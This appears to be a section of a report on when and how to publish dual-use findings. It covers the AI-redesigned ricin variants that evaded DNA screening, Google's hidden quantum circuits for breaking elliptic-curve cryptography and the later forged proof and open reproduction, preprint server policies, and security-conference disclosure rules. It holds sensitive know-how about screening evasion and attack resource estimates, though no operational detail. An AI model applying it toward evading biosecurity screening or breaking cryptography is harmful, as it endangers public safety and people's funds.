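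According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, the work began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an October workshop with Bruce Wittmann and David Baker. They used AI to redesign the toxin ricin, and nearly all the redesigned versions passed screening at four DNA companies. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them against distributing the paper.

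The researchers spent the next two years on the repair before publishing their full account in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, describes how the team helped four DNA companies test and improve their software. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences and missed 3%. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the resulting proteins would work.

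The repair made it safer to publish the general finding, but the remaining 3% was a reason to keep the sequences themselves from the public. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the restricted data and code. Horvitz described the arrangement in a Microsoft blog post, *When AI Meets Biology* (2025):

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, employer and intended use.
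2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS supplies material from the appropriate tier. The tiers run from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and the most hazardous software.

The rules also allow IBBIS to declassify material once it is out of date, and to hand its role to another trusted organisation if it can't continue. Access decisions may go on for many years, long after the authors have changed jobs, so somebody has to manage access to a restricted finding for that long.

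This arrangement is fairer to outside scientists than one where authors share data with people they know, because a stranger can apply and expect the same questions as anyone else. But a small screening company still has to wait for a committee before it can test its own software on the sequences, and ordinary readers have to trust results they can't repeat. The confidentiality agreement may deter misuse, but a file can't be retrieved once an approved user has passed it on.

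The approach is spreading to AI tools as well as data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 report for the biosecurity programme NTI|bio, in which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed basing access to a biological AI tool on its level of risk.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

Authors can also publish a result and keep the whole method secret. Google tried this in 2026 with an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet. The attack required a much larger quantum computer than anyone had built, but someone with such a computer could use it to work out other people's private keys and spend their money.

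Craig Gidney designs such attacks at Google. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that about a year earlier he had found a way to cut the resources needed for this attack by a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack requires. When he planned to publish this improvement too, people objected for the first time.

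Their case rested on timing. Gidney thinks a quantum computer able to break this cryptography probably won't be built within a few years, but he puts the chance that one will be at over 10%. If one is, some companies, especially hardware makers, may not have replaced their cryptography in time, and the details might then help attackers more than defenders. Far too many systems needed replacing for an ordinary embargo to work.

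Saying nothing would also have been risky. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that Gidney and his co-authors eventually published, argues that people who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs may put off replacing their cryptography. But if the team had announced a lower estimate without evidence, many people in cryptocurrency would not have believed it, and unfounded alarm could itself damage a currency that depends on public confidence.

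The compromise was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without revealing the method behind it. The lock group could do something similar by asking a landlord to buy a lock, then opening it in front of him with the radio hidden in a bag. The landlord would know the group hadn't tampered with the lock because he chose it himself, but he wouldn't learn how they opened it.

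Google's secret was a circuit, meaning a list of operations for a quantum computer. The circuit adds two points on an elliptic curve, which is the most expensive part of the attack. The proof worked as follows:

1. The team wrote a public program that runs any circuit it receives on 9,024 test inputs, checks the answers and measures the circuit's size.
2. The team published a digital fingerprint of its secret circuit, so that it could not substitute a different one later.
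3. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, which prevented the team from choosing easy ones.
4. Special software ran the program on the secret circuit and produced a short proof that the circuit had passed.

Anyone could then check the proof on their own computer. A circuit that gave wrong answers for one input in a thousand would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all 9,024 tests. The whole attack needs 28 additions, so that error rate would spoil only about 3% of attempts.

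The proof covered only the size of the addition circuit. Babbush and colleagues also estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and could find a key about nine minutes after seeing the matching public key. Both figures depend on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

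Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the result on 31 March in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to publish in the same way.

### A forged proof

Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a fake proof of an even better circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the mistakes the firm had found in Google's checking program. To save time, the program did not confirm that each operation in a circuit was valid, so a deliberately malformed operation could do the work of a resource-intensive one without adding to the count. Another mistake let a circuit erase information in a way that no quantum computer can.

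The forged proof put the circuit's count of resource-intensive operations at zero, when the actual count was about six million. Google's unpatched software accepted it as genuine. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on 15 April, and their scientific claims still held.

Somebody who wanted to frighten Bitcoin owners could have used the mistakes to forge a proof of an imminent attack, and sold the currency before anyone noticed. Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove the need for trust, because readers who would otherwise rely on quantum experts have to rely on programmers and the proof software. The firm also pointed out that it found the flaws only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions.

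### An open reproduction after 63 days

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria released his own circuits, with a full explanation and code. This was 63 days after Google's paper, according to a consultant's article, *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

The table compares the two sets of circuits. Logical qubits are the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, each made from many physical qubits. Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. Each team designed one circuit to save memory and another to save time.

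| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, to save memory | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, to save memory | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, to save time | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, to save time | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives the formula behind the last column. If one addition takes *Q* Toffoli gates, the whole attack takes about:

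28 × (3 × 2^16 + *Q*)

The attack processes two 256-bit numbers in 16-bit pieces, which takes 32 additions. A table of stored answers replaces one of them and ordinary computing replaces three, leaving 28. The term 3 × 2^16 accounts for looking up stored points three times during each addition. Google's announcement gave rounded upper limits of 90 million and 70 million gates for its two versions, each of which uses slightly more qubits than the addition circuit alone. The best earlier design needed about 200 million gates and twice as many qubits.

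Schrottenloher could build on earlier published work. A few months before the proof appeared, Gidney's team had published a way to multiply numbers using less memory, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive step in adding points on a curve. Gidney writes that anyone could have uncovered the secret by reading the team's earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and that Schrottenloher did. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone had called this kind of risk the "composition problem", where two pieces of research that look harmless separately can become dangerous in combination.

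Others soon went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved the same kind of circuit. By 26 July, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates in their best entry was less than half of Google's figure. The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's, so the organisers also built a version of the circuit suited to the real attack, with 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs from Initio Intelligence that needed 25 to 28 million gates and 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits for the whole attack.

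Because the contest's circuits were public, people could also find and fix errors in them, which nobody outside Google could do with the hidden circuit. The contest's 1,162-qubit circuit gave a wrong answer for about one input in 500. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reported a repaired circuit that made no detected errors on 100,000 inputs.

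### Whether open publication would have been better

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, he wrote that hiding the method had negligible benefits and many costs, and concluded: "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons why such proofs would fail even if no earlier paper gave the method away:

- Announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
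- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it.
- The proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the method.

The timing gives some support to the first two. Gidney had his improvement for about nine months before the proof appeared, and nobody else published a match in that time. Schrottenloher matched it two months after the announcement. But the team's paper on multiplication also came out during those nine months, so Schrottenloher might soon have matched it without the announcement, and one case isn't enough to separate the paper's effect from the announcement's.

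Schrottenloher took his main idea from the earlier Google paper, and the contest's circuits used the same idea. If nobody had published it, the reproduction might have taken much longer, so 63 days is a poor estimate of how long a method with no published precursors would stay secret. The risk of threats, however, would be greater for such a finding, because fewer people could supply the method.

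Attention probably has the same effect here, as the Navier–Stokes rumour suggests. A zero-knowledge proof may help a search more than a rumour does, because it shows exactly what somebody has achieved. Google's proof also required a public program that could test any circuit. AI agents work well when they can test each attempt automatically, as they could in the contest. A program that lets readers trust the proof may therefore also help others rebuild the method.

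Gidney's judgement that the benefits were negligible depends on the fact that nobody had a quantum computer that could run the attack. Two months of secrecy therefore protected nobody's money. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take years, and Google is aiming for 2029. The case for secrecy would have been stronger if attackers could have used the method immediately and defenders had needed only six weeks to repair the vulnerability. Researchers may face a harder choice over the findings they were withholding in December 2026, which concern cryptography in current use.

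The failure of Google's experiment is a better reason not to announce a new and immediately usable finding than to publish it in full. When one company can make the repair, coordinated disclosure gives its engineers the full method, which is more useful to them than a proof.

Before announcing a result without its method, authors should test how easily others could work out the method. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, give it the published papers in the field and the exact claim they plan to announce, and ask it to reconstruct the method. If it succeeds, withholding the method will protect almost nobody. A failure is weaker evidence that withholding will work, because somebody with a better model or thousands of agents might still succeed.

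Publishing proof of a result without its method is most useful when there are too many defenders to tell privately, they won't act without evidence, and they can finish the repair before anyone reconstructs the method. Cryptocurrency owners are numerous and often sceptical, but they could not have replaced their cryptography in 63 days.

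## When to post a preprint

Authors who plan to release a finding in parts can lose that option when they post a preprint, because a preprint usually contains the whole paper. Suppose the door-lock group posts its manuscript in May, and in September a referee asks the group to leave out the exact radio commands. The conference can publish a version without them, but anyone can still read them in the May version. Authors therefore need to treat the day they post a preprint as the day of publication and finish their reassessment before then.

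### What the servers check

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, relies on volunteer moderators. They check that a submission is on topic, original and properly written. arXiv's published examples of reasons to decline a paper do not include the danger that someone could misuse it, although arXiv reserves the right to decline anything. Its recent rules mostly concern papers written by AI. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. According to The Decoder, arXiv also takes review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has accepted them, so the authors of a survey of attack methods can't post it there at submission.

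Cryptographers have their own preprint server, the Cryptology ePrint Archive, run by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). The archive does not referee papers beyond checking that they seem to be about cryptology and meet some minimal criteria and publishing conditions.

The biology server bioRxiv screens papers for danger before posting them. According to bioRxiv (2022), its staff first check that a submission is complete, is a research article and does not identify patients, and software checks for plagiarism. A volunteer scientist then considers whether the paper is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Doubtful cases go to the staff, and sometimes to the founders or outside advisers. Screening usually takes 24 to 48 hours, and about 5% of submissions fail it for one reason or another. medRxiv, the equivalent for medicine, takes two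 to four days and lists "dual-use research of concern" among the material it screens for.

Both servers decline papers that may pose a biosecurity threat, but the reason they have given fits other papers better. BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021) says they decline such papers because wrong conclusions could cause harm, and recommends peer review instead. When medRxiv opened, one of its founders described the screening question to MDedge in similar terms. That test is right for a paper that mistakenly claims a vaccine is unsafe, but a paper that describes an attack is most dangerous when its conclusions are correct. Referees don't make such a paper safer to publish by confirming that the attack works.

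### What happens to earlier versions

Authors can correct a preprint by posting a new version, but the old one stays public. According to *Withdrawing an article*, even withdrawing a paper from arXiv only adds a version that has no text and gives the reason. Readers can still open the full text of every earlier version. arXiv considers removing a paper completely only if the person who submitted it had no legal right to grant the licence.

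Withdrawal can even make matters worse, because the reason is public. An author who writes that the method is too dangerous to share tells every visitor that an earlier version describes it. Withdrawn papers are also easy to find in bulk. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 of them from arXiv for research on why scientists retract their work, and released scripts for extracting the full text of some.

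bioRxiv and medRxiv keep withdrawn papers readable too, with a watermark. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) allows an exception in very rare cases, such as when information in a paper endangers the public. But search engines and other services index preprints as soon as they appear, and nobody can remove the copies that readers have already saved.

According to IACR's *Cryptology ePrint Archive*, a description from 2000, authors used to be able to remove a paper from the cryptography archive, though the archive always kept the title and abstract. Today the page for the withdrawn *Paper 2004/004* (2004) still links to all its versions, so authors should assume that whatever they post there will stay.

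### The study of 52,000 bioRxiv preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for dual-use content among papers that bioRxiv had already posted. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025.
2. A program searched these for terms from US and international control lists, such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It found 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.
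3. The AI model GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, including whether the work made a pathogen deadlier or gave details of how to produce it. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order.
4. The researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

They flagged 232 of the 1,000. If the other 1,361 papers were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the whole collection. Only 13 of the 232 reached the threshold in all three groups of criteria, which covered dual-use research of concern, pathogens with pandemic potential, and sensitive practical details.

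A flag often reflects a paper's subject more than its danger. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people. In the example the researchers gave GPT-4.1 to follow, a bird flu study scores the maximum of 5 on this criterion because of the virus it examines, so a vaccine study of the same virus might get flagged too. One paper they discuss, on how a bat coronavirus infects human cells, had a legitimate public health purpose and has also appeared in *PLOS Pathogens*.

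The scores were also inconsistent. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the keyword-matched papers an average of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Sharma and colleagues measured how well GPT-4.1 agreed with itself across its three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Two of the least consistent criteria were details of weaponisation (0.40) and ways to make or acquire a dangerous agent (0.33), which are among the things an attacker would most want to know.

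Even a perfectly consistent model could not have judged uplift from this material. The instructions an attacker needs are usually in the methods section, the supplementary files or the code, and Sharma and colleagues read none of these. An abstract can sound alarming when the paper contains nothing that isn't already in a textbook, or dull when the appendix contains a complete protocol. It also doesn't show what readers could already do without the paper.

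The study shows that papers on sensitive subjects regularly pass bioRxiv's screening, but it can't show whether the volunteers overlooked them or considered them and correctly let them through.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors tick a box to declare dual-use content when they post, and that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to readers whose identity they have confirmed. But public declarations would also give malicious readers a list of papers to start with.

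They also propose using such scores to keep hazardous papers out of AI training data. This could reduce the hazardous knowledge built into future models. But as they acknowledge, a model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous paper that somebody gives it, so filtering doesn't undo a posting.

### Four times to post

Suppose the lock group tells the lock maker about the flaw in April and submits its paper in May. The repair comes out in July, the powerful AI model in August, and the conference's acceptance in September. The group could post its preprint at four different times:

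| Timing | Credit | Anonymous review | Outside checking | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At submission, in May | Public date in May | Referees can find the authors' names | Anyone can test the full method from May | Burglars have the method two months before any repair |
| After the repair, in August | A rival could publish first | Names stay hidden for most of the review | Anyone can test it from August | Limited mainly to doors without the new software |
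| After acceptance, in September | A rival has even longer | Names stay hidden throughout | Only the referees and the lock maker until September | Depends on how many doors have the new software by then |
| Short version in May, details in August | May for the result, August for the method | Referees can find the authors' names | Little until August | Burglars learn in May that there is something to find |

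Posting early draws attention to a paper as well as establishing its date. Manusights cites a 2019 study by Fu and Hughey of 74,239 journal articles, in which those with a bioRxiv preprint had 36% more citations on average. The study was observational, so part of the difference may be because researchers choose to post their best work. A larger audience for an attack paper probably also includes more people who would misuse it.

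How much a preprint weakens anonymous review depends on the field. IACR (2014) encourages authors to post every submission as soon as practical. It sees no conflict with anonymity, which in its view is meant to protect referees who don't want to know who wrote a paper. The journal IACR Communications in Cryptology likewise allows a full version on the archive if the submission doesn't refer to it, though a curious referee can still search for the title. At ICLR, submissions are public anyway, so holding back the preprint protects very little.

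Waiting for acceptance is the hardest choice to justify on safety grounds, because the committee's decision date does not depend on how many doors have been repaired. If the committee rejects the paper, the group may wait many more months for another decision while other lock makers remain unaware of the flaw. Waiting is also impossible for a preprint on medRxiv, which does not take papers that a journal has already accepted.

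If the group posts in May, it should judge the risk for the whole time the paper will be online. Few burglars could use the method in May, but the paper will still be available when the August model arrives. Posting early is safer only if enough landlords and lock makers respond to the warning before August.

Authors can warn people in a short first version that leaves out the commands. arXiv's *Submission Version Availability* lets authors post a condensed version and a full version of the same work under one identifier, each with its own date. But arXiv expects submissions to be self-contained and may decline those without substantive research, and medRxiv asks for complete manuscripts, so either server may reject a bare announcement.

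For the lock, posting after the repair is the best of the four options, provided that the maker is working to a deadline. A server like bioRxiv does not let authors choose a posting date or request an embargo, so a group using one should wait until the agreed date to submit. A preprint submitted a week early could appear before the repair. If no repair is possible and people can protect themselves only by changing what they do, the group has more reason to post a short version early.

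### Proving priority without showing the work

Many authors post early because they fear that a rival, or somebody with many AI agents, will publish first. They can establish a date without revealing anything by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the manuscript, as Google did for its secret quantum circuit. The fingerprint is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that gives the same string.

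The lock group would proceed as follows:

1. It adds a long random number to the final manuscript and saves the file.
2. It computes the file's fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint where somebody else records the date, such as a public mailing list or a timestamping service.
4. When it publishes the paper, it also releases the original file, and anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

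The random number prevents guessing. If the group fingerprinted only the sentence that gives the lock's secret code, and the lock had 10,000 possible codes, a rival could try them all in under a second.

Centuries ago, scientists used anagrams as a cruder version of this. In 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled Latin sentence announcing what he had seen around Saturn, and Johannes Kepler wrongly unscrambled it into a claim that Mars had two moons. A fingerprint avoids this ambiguity because in practice it matches only one file.

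A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not that the result is correct or that the person who published the fingerprint wrote the file. Somebody could also fingerprint a hundred manuscripts with different answers and later reveal only the right one. Other researchers may still credit whoever first published something readable, since nobody can learn from or build on a string of characters.

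Publishing the fingerprint doesn't warn defenders either, but the group's April report to the lock maker does. The report also gives the group a second dated record, held by a witness who has read the details, and the maker can name the group when it announces the repair. The group should publish the fingerprint without saying what it is for, because describing the result could start the kind of search that followed Google's announcement.

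### Whether to check before posting

The case for posting quickly is that readers can find mistakes and the paper can reach people the authors would never think to tell. The lock group can write to the lock maker, but it has no list of the landlords who bought the lock or the small companies that use the same radio chip. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter argued for "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs, and wanted researchers to consider serious risks before starting the work.

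This argument is convincing for most research, and for findings that readers can act on at once. It is weaker when readers must wait for someone else to fix the flaw. A landlord who reads the preprint in May can't install a software fix that comes out in July, though he could add a second lock. The people who can write the fix learn about the flaw sooner from a direct report than from a preprint they might not read.

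The case for checking first is that posting is irreversible and authors decide on it alone. If five groups have the same finding and four hold it back, the least cautious group decides for everyone. Authors can also avoid a journal's stricter rules by posting before they submit. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a project proposal, recommends that preprint servers screen for dual-use research, partly because a successful trial would give other servers and journals a procedure to copy.

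Putting the servers in charge raises several objections. A volunteer with a day or two can't test an attack or survey what current AI models already do. Authors turned away by a server can post on their own website, and the proposal itself warns that rejected papers might collect in one place, where people who want to do harm could easily find them. Experts also disagree about what is dangerous. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers of a report on DNA screening tended to have outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

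These objections apply much less to a check that the authors arrange themselves. The lock group could ask a colleague from outside the project to spend a day with the full manuscript and a current open-weight model, looking for anything a burglar could use before the repair. Even a week would be short compared with the months of review that follow. If the colleague raises a problem after the group has submitted the paper to arXiv, the group can still delete the submission until arXiv announces it.

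## What journals and conferences require

After researchers such as the door-lock group submit a paper, the journal or conference can ask them to explain its risks, demand changes, refuse the paper or delay its publication. Journals and conferences do most of this around the time of submission, so authors need to know before they submit what they can still change afterwards.

### Security conferences

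The three largest security conferences differ on several points that matter for dual-use findings. The table compares USENIX's preliminary 2027 call, IEEE's 2027 call, and ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers*.

| | USENIX Security '27 | IEEE Symposium 2027 | ACM CCS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' account of the risks | Recommended appendix | Required field on the submission form | Required appendix if there may be ethical concerns |
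| Deadline for telling vendors of a flaw | None in the call | End of the rebuttal period | None in the call |
| When authors can withdraw | Before the decision, if the chairs approve | Until they receive their reviews | Only after the decision |
| When accepted papers appear | After the final-text deadline, or on the opening day | As soon as the final text is in | On the opening day |

All three expect authors to judge the risk by the time they submit. USENIX has recently relaxed its requirements. In 2025 it required an ethics section in every paper. In 2026, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* listing, authors had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines and considered the ethics of their work. For 2027 the ethics appendix is optional, because USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis and wants to focus effort on new or substantial risks. Referees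 still assess the ethics of every submission, including the possible consequences of publication, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

An optional appendix works only if authors recognise that their paper is risky. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior, for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, and heard that the papers with the worst ethical problems are often those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies. The lock group should therefore write the appendix even where it is optional.

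IEEE and USENIX introduced research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. Hantke and colleagues describe how such a committee usually works:

1. A referee flags a paper on the review form.
2. One or two committee members read the paper and put questions to the authors through the submission system.
3. The committee recommends what to do.
4. The conference's chairs decide, and they can reject the paper or, in some cases, publish it with a statement about the ethical concerns.

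CCS leaves this work to the chairs of its subject tracks. Under either arrangement, a paper gets a closer look only if a referee notices a problem. Some of the researchers interviewed worried that referees focused on technical questions would miss such problems, and one researcher suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers.

Approval from a university review board doesn't settle whether research is ethical to publish. The standard example is the "hypocrite commits" study, in which University of Minnesota researchers submitted flawed code to the Linux project, without telling its developers, to see whether it would be accepted. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* recount that peer reviewers advised the researchers to consult their university's review board, which concluded that the work did not involve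 human subjects. IEEE accepted the paper for its 2021 symposium, and the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. University boards exist mainly to protect people who take part in experiments, and they may decline to consider a software flaw or have nobody who understands it. ACM CCS now tells authors that a board's approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient.

### Telling the vendor in time

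IEEE has the firmest rule on disclosure. It strongly recommends that authors tell the vendors of affected products before submitting a paper, and requires them to do so by the end of the rebuttal period, when authors answer the referees' questions. Authors who haven't told the vendors when they submit must explain why and describe their plan for doing so. If they can't meet the rebuttal deadline, they must write to the chairs, who allow longer delays only in exceptional cases. The conference has no conditional acceptance, so referees may reject a paper because its authors still haven't told the vendors.

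This rule ensures that the vendor hears about the flaw, but it doesn't guarantee enough time to repair it. Suppose the rebuttal period ends two weeks before the decision, and the authors tell the vendor on the last permitted day. If they submit the final text a month after acceptance, IEEE publishes it immediately, and the vendor has had about 44 days. The lock maker in the earlier example needed 60 days to write and test its new software.

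A smaller security conference, Applied Cryptography and Network Security (ACNS), counts back from publication instead. Its 2026 *Call for Papers*, adapted from IEEE's, treats telling the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with the authors' duties. This method is better because attackers get the paper at publication, but 45 days would still give the lock maker two weeks less than it needs.

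Referees mostly have to trust authors who say they have told someone about a flaw. IEEE asks authors to leave out the full catalogue numbers of the flaws they found, because a number could reveal who reported the flaw and so break the anonymity of the review. Without the number, referees also lose the easiest way to look up the flaw and check whether the vendor has repaired it. The lock group could keep its dated correspondence with the lock maker and offer it to the chairs, who already know the authors' names.

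Experienced researchers want some flexibility in these rules. Several of those Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned vendors that had broken earlier embargoes and hardware makers whose products take years to change. A rigid deadline would not suit either case.

### Code and data

Security conferences have been pressing authors to share their code. USENIX and ACM CCS both ask for it within three days of the paper deadline but allow exceptions. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for not making something public. For its 2026 conference, it gave attacks on unrepaired flaws as an example of what authors might withhold, but still expected them to publish everything else. CCS accepts concerns about disclosure and the danger of releasing attack methods too early, and encourages authors to supply a partial, synthetic or redacted version that referees can still use. IEEE S&P only encourages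 authors to share their code.

Authors who withhold code from the public may still be expected to show it to referees. USENIX asks authors to submit the code if at all possible and to list in an appendix which parts will stay private. At CCS, referees may reject a paper if they need the code to evaluate its main claim and the authors haven't justified leaving it out.

These rules make it hard to act on a reassessment during review. After the three days, authors at USENIX and CCS may not change the files until the review is over, and CCS rejects papers whose authors do. If the lock group realises in the sixth week that one script is far more dangerous than it thought, it can't simply delete the script. USENIX also requires authors to publish their code as a condition of acceptance, except for the parts they can't make public, and a committee checks the links again before the final version.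 A group that called its code harmless in August and changes its mind in December would have to persuade the chairs. Groups should therefore mark any doubtful files as private when they submit.

Sharing code with referees in confidence also carries some risk. In January 2026, intruders broke into the HotCRP submission software through a flaw that had been in its development version since October. According to Kohler's *Security notice 202601* (2026), the flaw let any author download other authors' submissions, but not choose which ones. On the same day, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL reported a separate, critical flaw that could have let an attacker run programs on the server. CCS asks authors to print the link to their code in the paper, so anyone who steals a manuscript may get the code as well. CCS also lets authors give referees credentials for opening the files, and the lock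 group could ask the chairs to pass on the password separately.

### Embargoes on accepted papers

Authors can ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. For first-cycle papers, whose final text is due on 14 January, this can delay publication by almost seven months. Authors can make the request until 11 February, but USENIX publishes first-cycle papers after the January deadline, so a paper may already be online if its authors wait until February. Asking on the day they submit the final text avoids this risk.

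Second-cycle authors can request an embargo until 1 July, but they gain nothing by it because their papers are held until the opening day. The call offers no embargo that lasts beyond that day or ends when a repair is ready. If the lock maker shipped its new software in March, the paper would stay hidden five months longer than necessary unless USENIX agreed to release it early. The paper would come out a month before the repair if the software were delayed until September.

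CCS holds every paper until the conference opens. In the second review cycle of 2026, decisions came out on 17 July and the conference opened on 15 November, so publication was automatically delayed by four months. IEEE has no such delay, so an author who needs one would have to ask the chairs for an exception, and should ask well before the decision.

An embargo on the paper may not cover its title. USENIX fixes the title a week before the submission deadline. IEEE fixes the title and abstract at registration. CCS also fixes them for the review, but lets authors adjust them in the final version. So the lock group should leave the brand and the word "radio" out of its title from the start, even though a vague title may interest fewer referees.

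### AI conferences

The main machine-learning conferences have asked broader questions about harm. These were their rules in 2025:

- NeurIPS had authors complete a checklist, printed with the paper, that asked about harmful uses and about safeguards for releasing risky models or data. Authors could answer "no" to a question, such as whether they were releasing their code, if they gave a reason.
- ICML required a statement on the work's wider impact, but supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing that needed highlighting.
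- ICLR had authors accept a code of ethics and encouraged them to add a short ethics statement.

Authors gave these answers when they submitted their papers. At NeurIPS and ICLR, referees could then flag a paper for people with more experience of ethical questions. A checklist reaches every author, including those who have never considered misuse, but it's easy to fill in without much thought. ICML's stock sentence suits a paper on faster matrix arithmetic, but it could be used just as easily in a paper that describes an attack.

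These questions also fit some AI findings better than others. Authors who release a model can describe its safeguards. Researchers who report a way to defeat another company's safeguards need to say whether they have told that company, but they could answer a question about "wider impact" without mentioning this. They would do well to follow IEEE's disclosure rule even when they submit to an AI conference.

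Authors can't take an ICLR paper back after the deadline, and their identities may leak during anonymous review. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles its reviews, was exposing the identities of authors and referees. OpenReview fixed the bug within an hour, but an hour after the fix ICLR learned that details of 10,000 submissions were already circulating. For most papers the leak harmed only the fairness of reviewing, but if a paper withholds part of a dangerous method, criminals could also use such a leak to identify who knows the missing part.

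Authors need to reread the call for papers each year. Half of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that the guidelines changed annually, and the AI conferences also revise theirs often.

### Journals

Biology journals have dealt with dual-use papers since at least 2003, when a group of editors, including those of *Science*, *Nature* and the American Society for Microbiology's journals, published a joint statement on science and security. They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, also has a policy on dual-use research.

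Authors usually make the first judgement. The *Nature* journals, for example, use a reporting form for life-science papers with questions about hazards and particular experiments of concern, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Editors can then seek advice from biosecurity specialists and ask for changes during any round of revision. Journals have no opening day to meet, so an editor who learns that a new AI model makes a method easier to misuse can hold the paper for another month. A conference committee would find this much harder.

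Editors can use this freedom only if they know what to ask. Sharma and colleagues describe the MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) framework, which several journals tried out between 2017 and 2019. It gave authors a free-text box to disclose any dual-use oversight of their work. The box had no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risks, and the framework left the whole task to the authors at publication. An editor who read "approved by our committee" would not know when the committee met or what it had considered.

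Sharma and colleagues also argue that journals have not meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since the rise of generative AI. Most policies start from lists of pathogens and experiments. Such a list might not cover a program that designs new toxins, because its developers never handled a living organism.

### Rules that apply before submission

Some authors have obligations long before an editor sees their paper. According to Sharma and colleagues, fewer than 25 countries formally oversee dual-use research in the life sciences. The United States has some of the most detailed rules.

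The US government issued its current policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in May 2024. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025 and covers life-science research that the government funds. A researcher first checks whether a project involves both a listed type of agent and a listed type of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A committee at the researcher's institution reviews that assessment. If the project falls within the policy, the institution and the funding agency must agree on a plan to reduce its risks before the work begins.

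The policy goes further than the conference rules by requiring researchers to keep checking whether it now covers their project, and institutions to review an agreed plan at least once a year. The plan must also cover how the researchers will communicate their results. A virologist whose experiment gives an unexpectedly dangerous result therefore has to raise it before writing the paper, and can do so with a committee that already knows the project.

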